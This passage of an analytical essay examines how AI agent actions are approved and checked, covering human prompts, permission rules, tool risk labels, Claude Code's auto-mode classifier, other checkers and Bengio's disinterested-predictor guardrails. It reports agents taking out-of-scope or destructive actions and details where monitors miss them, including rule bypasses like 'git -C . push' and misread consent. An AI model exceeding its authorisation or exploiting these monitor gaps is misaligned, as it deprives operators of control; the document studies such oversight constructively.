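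### When asking is worth the cost

The snapshot example shows how much a low catch rate matters. As before, B is the $200 benefit of deleting, H is the $50,000 loss and p is the probability that the snapshot is in use. Asking costs c = $20 of an employee's time. The reviewer stops a share q of harmful deletions and, for now, never refuses a harmless one. Asking changes the result only when the deletion is harmful and the reviewer stops it. That happens with probability p × q and saves H − B, or $49,800. Asking therefore beats deleting outright when

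p > c / (q(H − B)).

For a perfect reviewer this gives the same 0.04% as before, but for one who catches 13.6% the threshold rises to 0.30%.

Asking must also be better than leaving the snapshot alone, which has no benefit or risk. With a perfect reviewer, it is better until p reaches 90%. With a reviewer who catches 13.6%, it is better only until p reaches 0.42%, because above that the harmful deletions the reviewer approves outweigh the value of the freed space. Asking is then the best of the three options only when p is between 0.30% and 0.42%. Such a range exists only if the catch rate q exceeds cH / (B(H − B)), which is about 10% here. At the 5% catch rate that Anthropic measured after 50 prompts, asking is never the best option.

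These figures don't include false alarms. With the simplest prompt, Hossain and colleagues' reviewers refused 8.3% of harmless requests. At that rate, false alarms would cost an average of about $17 in lost savings for each harmless deletion, nearly as much as the employee's time. With the same reviewers' 45% catch rate, the threshold at which asking becomes better than deleting rises from 0.09% to 0.16% when false alarms are included.

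However, this calculation understates the value of quick checks because it combines the cost of a fifteen-minute investigation with the catch rate of someone clicking through prompts. At the same hourly rate, a sixteen-second look costs about 36 cents. At that cost, ignoring false alarms, asking is better than deleting once p exceeds 0.005%, even if the reviewer's catch rate is only 13.6%.

But a quick check may also make the reviewer less attentive to later prompts. Suppose 50 routine prompts lower the catch rate from 17% to 5%, and the agent then proposes a deletion with a 2% chance of causing the loss. The lower catch rate adds 0.12 × 0.02 × $49,800, or about $120, to the deletion's expected cost. So an operator who wants people to catch the dangerous deletion has a reason not to ask them about harmless commands.

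### Rules set in advance

An agent can ask for approval less often if routine cases are settled beforehand. Claude Code lets users write rules that allow, deny or require a prompt for certain kinds of command. Deny rules take priority over ask rules, and ask rules over allow rules, so a narrow permission cannot override a broad ban. An operator could let the agent list snapshots freely but require a prompt before it deletes one. Whoever writes the rules considers the risk once for each type of action, while no agent is waiting for an answer.

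These rules match the text of a command, not its effect, so a rule against `git push`, which uploads code to a shared server, does not stop `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Users also write rules that are too broad. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every command starting with `python` or `node`, which in practice allows almost anything. Some users turn off the prompts completely to avoid answering hundreds in a session. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports of file damage.

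Yan tested whether people without a software background would do better with simpler rules. The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The task required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve or reject every action. In a second group, a model let eight actions through and asked participants about the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

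The group that wrote rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that reviewed every action. Its members set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of the overreach in those prompts. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead did so under an "allow" rule. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

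Fewer prompts did not improve people's judgment in this study. The group that saw ten prompts blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no more than the group that saw 18. A session of 18 prompts may be too short for fatigue to matter, and nobody risked real money or data. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra actions, since most participants approved a call to the airport that nobody had requested. Because the three designs differed in several ways, the experiment cannot show why people with rules approved more.

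Rules can reduce the burden only if people are willing to commit to them. Yan suggests narrower rules based on details such as the recipient or the amount. For the disk, an operator might let the agent delete copies it made that day and require approval for anything older.

### Risk labels from tool makers

Software can also use the tool maker's own description of a tool to decide when to ask for approval. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets makers attach risk labels. A "read-only" label means that a tool changes nothing, and a "destructive" label means that it may delete or overwrite things. The protocol's maintainers explain in a March post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that an agent's software might skip the prompt for a trusted read-only tool and ask before running a destructive one. Under the standard, an unlabeled tool counts as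 one that can change things and may be destructive.

A tool's maker knows what the tool can do but may gain from understating the risk, because a tool that triggers fewer approval prompts is more convenient. A malicious maker could label a tool "read-only" and have it delete files. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July 2026, therefore requires agent software to treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server (the program that provides the tools). It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. The labels are most useful when the operator already has reason to trust the maker, such as when a company builds its own internal tools.

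Even an honest label gives no probability of harm and little information about its severity. A deletion tool has the same label whether it is deleting a scratch file or the $50,000 snapshot. The risk also depends on what other tools the agent has. A tool that searches email is much more dangerous if the agent also reads text from strangers and can send data outside the company, because a stranger's hidden instructions could then lead it to leak private messages. The labels also do little to inform the person approving an action, since as of March 2026 no MCP software displayed them in its approval prompts.

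Someone other than the maker could label the tools. Yan had a language model classify tools from their names, descriptions and expected inputs, and compared the results with labels from three people. In a simulated ban on each type of action, the model's labels missed 14% of the tools that the ban should have stopped and blocked 4% of the others. Sending the model's least confident cases to a person reduced the misses only to 11%. With a model labeling the tools, the maker, who has an interest in a low rating, no longer assigns it, but the model still relies on the maker's description, which may be false.

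### What the operator can contribute

People miss many dangerous commands, but there are still good reasons to involve the operator. One is that an operator who owns the snapshot has the authority to accept a 2% chance of losing it, while neither the agent nor the tool maker is entitled to accept that risk on the operator's behalf. This justification is weaker when the loss would fall on somebody else, and it depends on the operator understanding the action. A user who approves sending report.csv has not knowingly agreed to send the raw invoice rows.

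The operator also has local knowledge. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study using interviews and a survey, software practitioners based permission decisions on an action's scope and risk, the task and the environment. They also cared whether the action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it.

But people do not always use what they know, or look for what they are missing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing agents whose work contained hidden faults. They ran tests and looked at the results, but these checks did not produce the evidence needed to reveal the faults. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding faults varied considerably.

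If the agent asks only "Do you want to proceed?", the operator has to work out which facts matter, estimate the risk and decide, all at once. It could help to ask instead for a specific fact the operator can supply, such as whether anyone restores from this snapshot, even once a year. Somebody with records of similar deletions could then use the answer to estimate the probability of harm.

Liability is another reason to involve the operator. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an older OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, argues that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that somebody has an incentive to prevent it. Some users already adjust their checks to the stakes. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto explains in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of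 customer stories published by Anthropic, that he uses the classifier for most work but checks each call himself when an agent touches live systems, adding that "you're still responsible for what happens".

However, liability can improve decisions only if the approver has a realistic chance of spotting the danger. Shavit and colleagues warn that a party may end up responsible for harm it could not reasonably have prevented. If a company made an employee approve 200 commands a night, it could blame the employee for a lost snapshot but would do little to prevent the loss.

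### Approving a plan instead of each step

People seem to scrutinise plans more than single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The 39% suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous ones, since they may reject many plans just because they dislike the approach.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of overseeing agents with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but participants' ability to stop such actions once they became visible did not improve as much. The benefit seems to come mainly from preventing bad steps before the work starts. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports another experiment with 48 participants,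 in which confirming work at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.54% and 81% of participants strongly preferred it. This supports grouping steps for approval, though the evidence is about speed and preference rather than safety.

A plan is particularly useful for catching mistakes about what an action will affect. When Anthropic's agent began deleting branches on a shared server, its user may have wanted to remove only local copies. A plan that mentioned the shared server would have given the user a chance to correct the misunderstanding before the agent deleted anything.

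Reviewing a plan can also be cheaper. If one fifteen-minute review covers forty similar snapshots, the cost per snapshot falls from $20 to 50 cents. If we again ignore false alarms, asking is then better than deleting without asking once p exceeds about 0.007%, even if the reviewer catches only 13.6% of harmful deletions. The employee could also mention the finance team's yearly restore once, and the agent could apply that information to all forty snapshots.

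*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that somebody who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a detail the plan leaves out. The operator might approve a sensible plan and never see that the agent has typed the wrong snapshot number. Showing people every step more clearly may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a better display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them more accurate. The operator can supply missing facts and approve the scope of the work, but software is better suited to checking each command against the approved plan.

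## A second model checks each action

The classifier that Anthropic compared with human reviewers is part of Claude Code's auto mode. Auto mode launched on 24 March 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*).

### One action's path through auto mode

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to free some storage space, and the agent proposes deleting the old snapshot. The software around the agent first checks whether a rule decides the case. It starts with the user's own rules, except that auto mode sets aside very broad permissions, such as one that allows any Python script. It then automatically allows tools that only read and most edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later. Deleting a snapshot fits neither group, so the software sends the action to the classifier.

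The classifier first answers with a single word, block or allow, and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage. If the answer is "block", the model receives the same input again, with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. It compares the action with a list of things to block, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user authorised. One current rule covers deleting a stored resource that the agent did not create and the user did not name, so the classifier should block the deletion at this second stage. A general request is not enough to override the rule. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

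The agent receives the refusal with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user starts seeing approval prompts again after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore usually leads to just one retry.

The classifier never outputs a probability or severity of harm. If the user now writes "delete snap-0412", it can allow the deletion whether the chance that somebody needs the snapshot is 0.1% or 2%. It checks what kind of danger the action poses and whether the user agreed to the action. It leaves the user, who named the snapshot, to judge how large the risk is.

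### What the classifier does not see

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. The software removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to make a bad decision, for example if the agent claimed that the user had already approved something similar.

The software also strips out command results, since these may contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate program scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. When Anthropic tried giving the classifier explanations and results as well, it became worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. The classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions when it was given only commands, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

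This design leaves the classifier without some relevant facts. The access log is the result of a command, so the classifier cannot distinguish a snapshot read yesterday from one that nobody has opened in two years. Since March, Anthropic has restored a few facts that software can look up without relying on the agent: whether a project has unsaved changes before a command that would discard them, and whether the destination is public or private before an upload of code. Operators can also write a small program that attaches notes to a command's result for the classifier to read. A company could use this to list the snapshots that its finance team restores from.

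### The March 2026 results

Anthropic reported the classifier's false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions it blocks) and its miss rate (the share of dangerous actions it lets through).

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
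| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose these rates held for deletions with a 2% chance of losing $50,000. The extra misses would cost 0.104 × 0.02 × $49,800, or about $104 per deletion, while the avoided false alarms would save at most 0.081 × 0.98 × $200, or about $16. The second look is clearly worth having for a routine command that could at worst waste a few minutes, but auto mode applies the same two stages to routine commands and high-stakes deletions.

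The 17% is based on only about nine misses. In most of those Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite history. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as covering a later, similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A better forecast of the damage would not have prevented these misses, because the classifier had already identified the danger.

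It is also hard to tell what the user has consented to when an agent delegates work to a second agent. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction as if a user had written it, so everything the second agent does looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instruction when the first agent sends it, and reviews the second agent's work before the first agent reads the report.

Anthropic has since changed the rules on consent. To clear a block, the user's message must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the consent covers one action unless the user says otherwise. "Don't push" counts as a prohibition until the user lifts it, although it can be lost to the classifier if the software shortens a long conversation. The user cannot clear a block on sending secrets or private code to an outside destination.

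The default classifier is now Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The improvement therefore extends beyond the examples Anthropic worked from. The 7% cannot be compared with the 17% on ordinary overeager actions, because the attacks were designed to be adversarial.

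### When nobody has stated the limits

Outside researchers have tested how coding agents handle requests with unclear limits. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran the first independent evaluation of auto mode, using deliberately ambiguous tasks. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave 128 tasks from that work to three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The tasks included cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and many requests did not specify whose jobs or files the agent could act on.

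The checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. None blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. These approval rates are much higher than Anthropic's 17%, but the tasks were different. Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, whereas in these tests the request often contained no sign that anything was wrong.

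Yang and colleagues then added one statement of the limits to each request and replayed the recorded actions. One statement allowed the agent to delete only files that were in the development environment, belonged to a user called alex and were part of the login component.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
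|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's first figure is 67% here and 54% in the original runs because the checker's answers vary. When it checked the same 24 actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so chance considerably affects any single verdict.

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A checker could have blocked these actions out of caution, but it could not have known they were wrong. Stronger models did not help Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, a stronger model reduced the misses from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because it refused every second-stage question, and the software treats a refusal as a block.

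Extra facts about the files and jobs did not help by themselves either. Across nine models, the miss rate was 58% with the usual inputs and 62% when the models also saw the results of commands. When the limits were stated, the miss rate fell to 9% with the usual inputs and 2% with the results. A checker can use the fact that a file belongs to somebody else only if it also knows whether other people's files are off limits.

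Yang and colleagues derived the added statements from the answer key, so the improvement is what an operator could expect from perfectly written limits. The agents also benefited, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the limits stated. In these tests, adding a sentence or two from the operator helped more than using a better checker.

### Checkers that look at consequences

A checker can also misjudge what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because it runs whatever instructions the project contains. A checker that reads only the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

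Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed container with no network access, after saving a snapshot of the container. It records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and which connections it attempted, then gives a short report to a second model. If that model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot. Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six other systems, including auto mode, on 682 tasks in which an agent could easily cause harm. Harm occurred in 6.7% of runs with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with the others. They also found that showing the second model a command's predicted effects reduced harm but not false alarms, while showing it the observed effects reduced both.

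A trial run works only for effects that stay inside the container. If the snapshot is stored with a cloud provider, the trial would show an attempt to contact the provider but not who needs the data.

When a trial is impossible, a checker can still read the current state of the system. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested checkers that see the user's instruction, the computer screen and the next proposed action. The best of them, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of 324 actions correctly. It then supervised a Claude agent on 45 tasks that contained a hidden hazard, such as a request to clear YouTube history from a browser that also held other history. The agent finished 17 tasks (37.8%) unsafely without the checker and 15 (33.3%) with it. The checker turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been going well.

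*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict the state after the action. A small neural network keeps a running numerical summary of everything the agent has seen and done, and predicts how the action would change that summary. It then uses this prediction to calculate one score for immediate danger and another for danger that builds up over several steps, such as when an agent finds a confidential file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds.

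Lin and colleagues set the intervention thresholds so that few safe runs would trigger an alarm. On new runs from the data set they used for training and calibration, DreamGuard flagged 3.7% of safe runs. With the same thresholds, it flagged between 9.8% and 29.4% of safe runs on three other data sets. Operators would need to recalibrate it on their own records. The thresholds also don't depend on how much a particular loss would cost, so a score of 0.3 leads to the same decision for a scratch file and for the $50,000 snapshot.

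OpenAI's checker for Codex, called Auto-review, reads more than Anthropic's does. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), it sees the results of commands and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. It reviews only actions that would cross the boundary of a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can work freely. The paper illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and asked the user in three.

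| Checker | What it takes in | What it outputs | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | User's messages and agent's commands | Allow or block | Missed 17% of real overeager actions; blocked 0.4% of real actions |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | The same, plus command results and the agent's visible messages | Approve or deny, with a reason | Missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions; denied 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
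| Best checker on OSGuard | User's instruction, current screen, proposed action | Allowed, unrelated or unsafe | 79.9% of labels correct |
| DreamGuard | Instruction, all earlier steps, proposed action | Pass, hold or block | Missed 3.7% to 25.8% of unsafe runs; flagged 3.7% to 29.4% of safe ones |
| Caper | Request, history, command and its observed effects | Allow or block, with a confidence and a reason | Harm in 6.7% of runs; blocked 1.0% of harmless tasks in a second test |

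The figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the designs. OpenAI measured auto-review's 9.7% on synthetic cases, while Anthropic measured auto mode's 17% on real ones. The 0.9% is also an uncertain estimate of the false-alarm rate, because users approve nearly everything and some of the denied requests may have been dangerous.

### Duties left undone

All these checkers evaluate only the actions an agent proposes. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, point out that an agent can also cause harm by omitting a necessary step. In one example, an agent added a "Remember me" option to a website's login page and finished when its tests passed. It never added the check that rejects expired sessions, so old logins kept working after they should have ended. A checker would have had no good reason to block any of the agent's commands.

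Such omissions were more common than forbidden actions in their study of coding tasks. Agents based on GLM-5.3 omitted a required safety step in 56.92% of runs that produced working code and took a forbidden action in 30.00%. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%. Another model assigned these causes, so some may be wrong, but the gap for GLM-5.3 is large.

Feng and colleagues then asked 14 existing models to list the duties left undone in 240 runs. Half of the runs had none. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 48.97% of the undone duties. ObligationGuard, a model they trained for this task, found 57.52%, but its list was complete and correct in only 21.67% of cases. Using it still raised an agent's rate of completing tasks securely from 6.5% to 15.1%.

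When an agent fails to do something, the checker has no command to block, so somebody has to review the whole task before the agent stops. For example, an agent might copy the snapshot to an open folder to inspect it, delete the original with full permission, and leave the copy where anyone can read it.

### How independent is a checker from the same developer?

In all three products that Yang and colleagues tested, the checker comes from the same developer as the agent, and Qwen Code uses one model for both jobs. Models with similar training may make similar mistakes, which would make a second estimator less protective against the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the agent's and checker's errors are equally large with a correlation of 0.8. The checker then overrates the plan that looks best to the agent by 0.8 × 1.54, or 1.23, standard deviations on average.

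In the earlier example, where each of ten plans would lose $100, the agent goes ahead 30% of the time with an independent second estimator. With a correlation of 0.8, it goes ahead about 82% of the time.

Measuring r requires numerical estimates from both the agent and the checker, and most of these checkers give only a verdict. The results on OSGuard allow a rough comparison instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the tasks with hidden hazards, and three models judged 58 actions from those runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 43.1% of them correctly, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 50.0% and GPT-5.1 56.9%. Claude's lower score is consistent with models judging their own work leniently, but each figure has a margin of about 13 percentage points, and Claude was also the weakest of the three on the whole test.

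In another part of the same test, however, Gemini was the best at judging actions that it had itself proposed after the researchers told it to be subtly unsafe. It judged 83.8% correctly, against 74.3% for GPT-5.1 and 57.1% for Claude. The two results are compatible, because a model may recognise harm that it would produce on purpose and still overlook a mistake that it would make itself.

AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 incident are more direct evidence of shared error within one model. When questioned separately without added clarifications, Mythos 5 usually repeated its mistake, but it was answering from the agent's own record of its work. Auto mode's classifier does not read the agent's account, so its errors should be less correlated with the agent's, even though Anthropic makes both models.

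A checker from another developer is not necessarily independent of the agent. On OSGuard, a Google model served as the checker and barely improved the Claude agent's safety. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan suggest that hazards which mislead agents are also hard for checkers to recognise. The nine models that Yang and colleagues compared, which included Claude and GPT models, also missed most out-of-scope actions when nobody had stated the limits. An agent and a checker that lack the same fact make the same mistake, whoever trained them. An operator who wants a more independent check may therefore gain more by giving the checker new information, such as the observed effects of a command or a list of snapshots in use, than by switching to another developer's model.

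A separate checker at least lacks the agent's motive to underestimate harm, because its only job, as Trębacz and colleagues note, is to decide whether the action should run. But the developer still has an interest in low estimates. Customers notice a false alarm at once but may discover a missed danger months later or never, so a developer that tunes its checker to complaints will tend to let too many dangerous actions through.

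## A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A developer can tune its checker to please customers because the checker is trained partly on people's reactions to its verdicts. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal, has proposed with several groups of colleagues that the estimate come instead from a system trained only to predict, which earns no reward for anything that follows from its answers. Separate software would compare the estimate with a limit that people had set. The predictor would also answer questions about harm directly, whereas watching an agent yields only bounds on the harm it expects. Bellot and colleagues see that limitation as support for giving AI systems explicit models of the world.

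### A cautious bound on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues ask how to limit risk when several theories fit the data and nobody knows which one is correct. Averaging the theories' estimates can give a low risk even when the correct theory predicts a high one. Always trusting the most pessimistic theory would be safe, but one far-fetched theory could then block every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore weight each theory by its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability (how plausible it was before the data came in) times the probability it gave to the data.

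Suppose three theories could explain how a company uses the old snapshot.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that the snapshot is in use | Counts as plausible if α is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody restores old snapshots | 90% | 0.1% | 1 |
| The finance team restores one every year | 9% | 2% | 0.09 |
| An undocumented system reads them | 1% | 10% | 0.01 |

The last column applies the paper's plausibility test. With the theories ranked from most to least probable, a theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm under any plausible theory.

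The chance averaged over the three theories is 0.37%, just under the break-even probability of 0.4%, so a rule based on expected harm would allow the deletion. With α at 0.05, the second theory counts and the bound is 2%. With α just under 0.005, the third counts too and the bound is 10%. Either bound would block the deletion.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the true chance of harm stays at or below this bound at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

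α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory).

The true theory must therefore be among those considered, with a prior above zero. If the finance team does restore the snapshot every year and no theory on the list allows for that, the guarantee does not hold.

The same condition can make the bound far too cautious. If the true theory had a prior of 10% and the designer wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.005. The bound is then 10%, about 27 times the average. If the true theory began as one of a million equally likely ones, α must be below one in 20 million. A theory with a posterior of one in ten million would still count, and among so many theories a few will probably predict disaster. Nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody knows its prior, and a careful designer has to assume a low one.

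A simpler version of the bound uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior and chance of harm. Here that is the yearly restore, at 2%. This version holds once there is enough data, but the theorem does not give the amount needed. It also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed process, but an agent's actions change what it observes next.

The researchers tested both versions in a simple game. A player repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown average rewards, and any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With a low α, the guardrail rejected almost every option, so the player rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few options and the player died often. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, so the cautious bound had no clear advantage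 in this test.

Choosing α partly means deciding how cautious to be, so the party that sets the limits should choose it. An operator who wants to weigh a $200 gain against a possible loss of $50,000 needs the average. The bound is more useful for harms that nobody may risk for any benefit.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose training neural networks to approximate posteriors over all theories of the real world, which no one can calculate exactly. One part of their system, Scientist AI, generates theories that explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The system is meant, among other things, to estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, so that software can block the action if the chance is too high.

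Scientist AI would learn from a fixed dataset, and training would change only its parameters, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement learning earns rewards by changing its surroundings. Scientist AI would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder to pursue a plan across many answers.

A system that learns from human writing could still pick up human goals, or repeat what people like to hear. The designers therefore want it to separate who wrote a statement from whether the statement is true. If a note in the storage system calls the snapshot obsolete, the data would record that an employee wrote this on a certain date, and the predictor would estimate separately whether the snapshot is obsolete. Claude Code's auto mode has to hide an agent's explanations from its classifier. A predictor that worked as intended could read them and treat them as claims by an interested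 party.

The approximation will contain errors. Training may miss a good theory entirely, or get the details of one slightly wrong. To handle slightly wrong details, Bengio and colleagues suggest calculating a range around each probability and using a stricter threshold when the range is wide. If the predictor put the chance of loss at 0.3%, with a range of 0.1% to 0.9%, a cautious guardrail with a 0.4% limit would block the deletion. The range is little help if training missed the theory that matters.

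### When the guardrail withholds an answer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the proposal as a formal argument. It calls a predictor disinterested if its training gives it no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. Developers may train the predictor to predict the consequences of its answers, but they may not reward, rank or select it for those consequences. They also may not choose between two saved versions by comparing their errors after deployment. They can still compare versions on a fixed set of past cases, and they can add what happens after deployment, as ordinary observations, to a larger data set for a later training run.

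The guardrail needs three things from the designer or operator: a harmful event H, which either happens or does not, a trigger threshold, and a description of the situation. The predictor then estimates the probability of H if the system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. The guardrail compares the two in log-odds:

Δ = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)],

where p₁ is the probability with the answer released and p₀ the probability with it withheld. If Δ reaches the threshold, the system withholds the answer. The same comparison can apply to an agent's action, with "do not act" or some other safe default in place of withholding.

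Suppose releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, or from odds of 1:999 to 1:99. The log-odds rise by ln(999/99), or about 2.3. They also rise by about 2.3 if the probability increases tenfold from one in a billion. The table shows what happens if the harm is a $50,000 loss.

| Chance if withheld | Chance if released | Change in log-odds | Added expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
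| 1 in a billion | 10 in a billion | 2.3 | Less than a tenth of a cent |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.3 | $450 |
| 50% | 90.9% | 2.3 | About $20,500 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.4 | $5,000 |

A threshold of 2 would block the first three and allow the fourth, although the fourth adds over ten times as much expected harm as the second. The rule also does not account for the benefit, so it treats an answer worth a million dollars the same as a worthless one.

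Using log-odds does have some advantages. Nobody has to agree on how high the background risk may be, since the rule measures only what the answer adds. If the predictor overstates the odds threefold both with and without the answer, the error cancels out. For an event such as an AI system escaping human control, a designer may also want to stop anything that multiplies the risk, even if the risk was small to begin with.

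To avoid infinite log-odds, the paper also replaces every probability below a small number ε with ε, but it doesn't specify ε's value. If ε were one in a million, the rule would treat a rise in the probability of H from one in a billion to one in a million as no change, though that rise might matter if H were a catastrophe.

For ordinary collateral harm, an operator could use the predictor without the rule. The predictor supplies both probabilities, and the operator multiplies the difference between them by the severity of the harm to get the added expected harm, then compares that with the benefit.

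### The main theorem

Training might still produce a predictor that underestimates harm in just the way that lets a disaster through. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H, over the whole deployment, by more than a set limit compared with never answering. They judge that rise by the ideal posterior, the probabilities that perfect reasoning would reach from the same data and prior. Their main theorem says that at every step of training

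P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Randomly initialised predictors can be grouped by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the ideal posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups. Among predictors with similar loss, training can multiply that share by at most C. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. If C is a million, the theorem gives no useful bound.

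The proof takes a few lines, and the main question is whether R and C are small. For R, the paper considers harms that need many coordinated errors. In its example, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm to 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 critical turns in each user's conversations. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. For C, the paper argues that training on a fixed data set gives no signal pointing towards the dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by accident.

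The paper offers the chatbot figure as an illustration, and its theorem does not assume that errors are independent. They often would not be, because one false belief can cause thousands of errors. A predictor that wrongly believed that people never need old backups would underestimate the harm every time it assessed deleting them. If 1% of predictors held that belief, about 1% would make all of those errors. The paper accepts that R could be much larger if harmful errors line up with changes that barely affect the training loss. Neither R nor C can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar loss, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small.

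The guarantee also requires the ideal posterior to be safe behind the same guardrail, and a rule that checks each answer separately does not ensure this. With a threshold of 1, ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.5 would all pass. If their effects added up, the odds would rise about 148-fold, taking a 0.1% chance of harm to about 13%. The paper suggests setting a risk budget for the whole deployment and counting each answer against it.

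The theorem doesn't cover most of the harms in the snapshot example. It concerns harms that take many coordinated errors or very large ones, but one wrong estimate is enough to lose a snapshot. It also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If the records don't include the finance team's yearly restore, a disinterested predictor could still put the risk at 0.1%.

### Who defines the harmful event?

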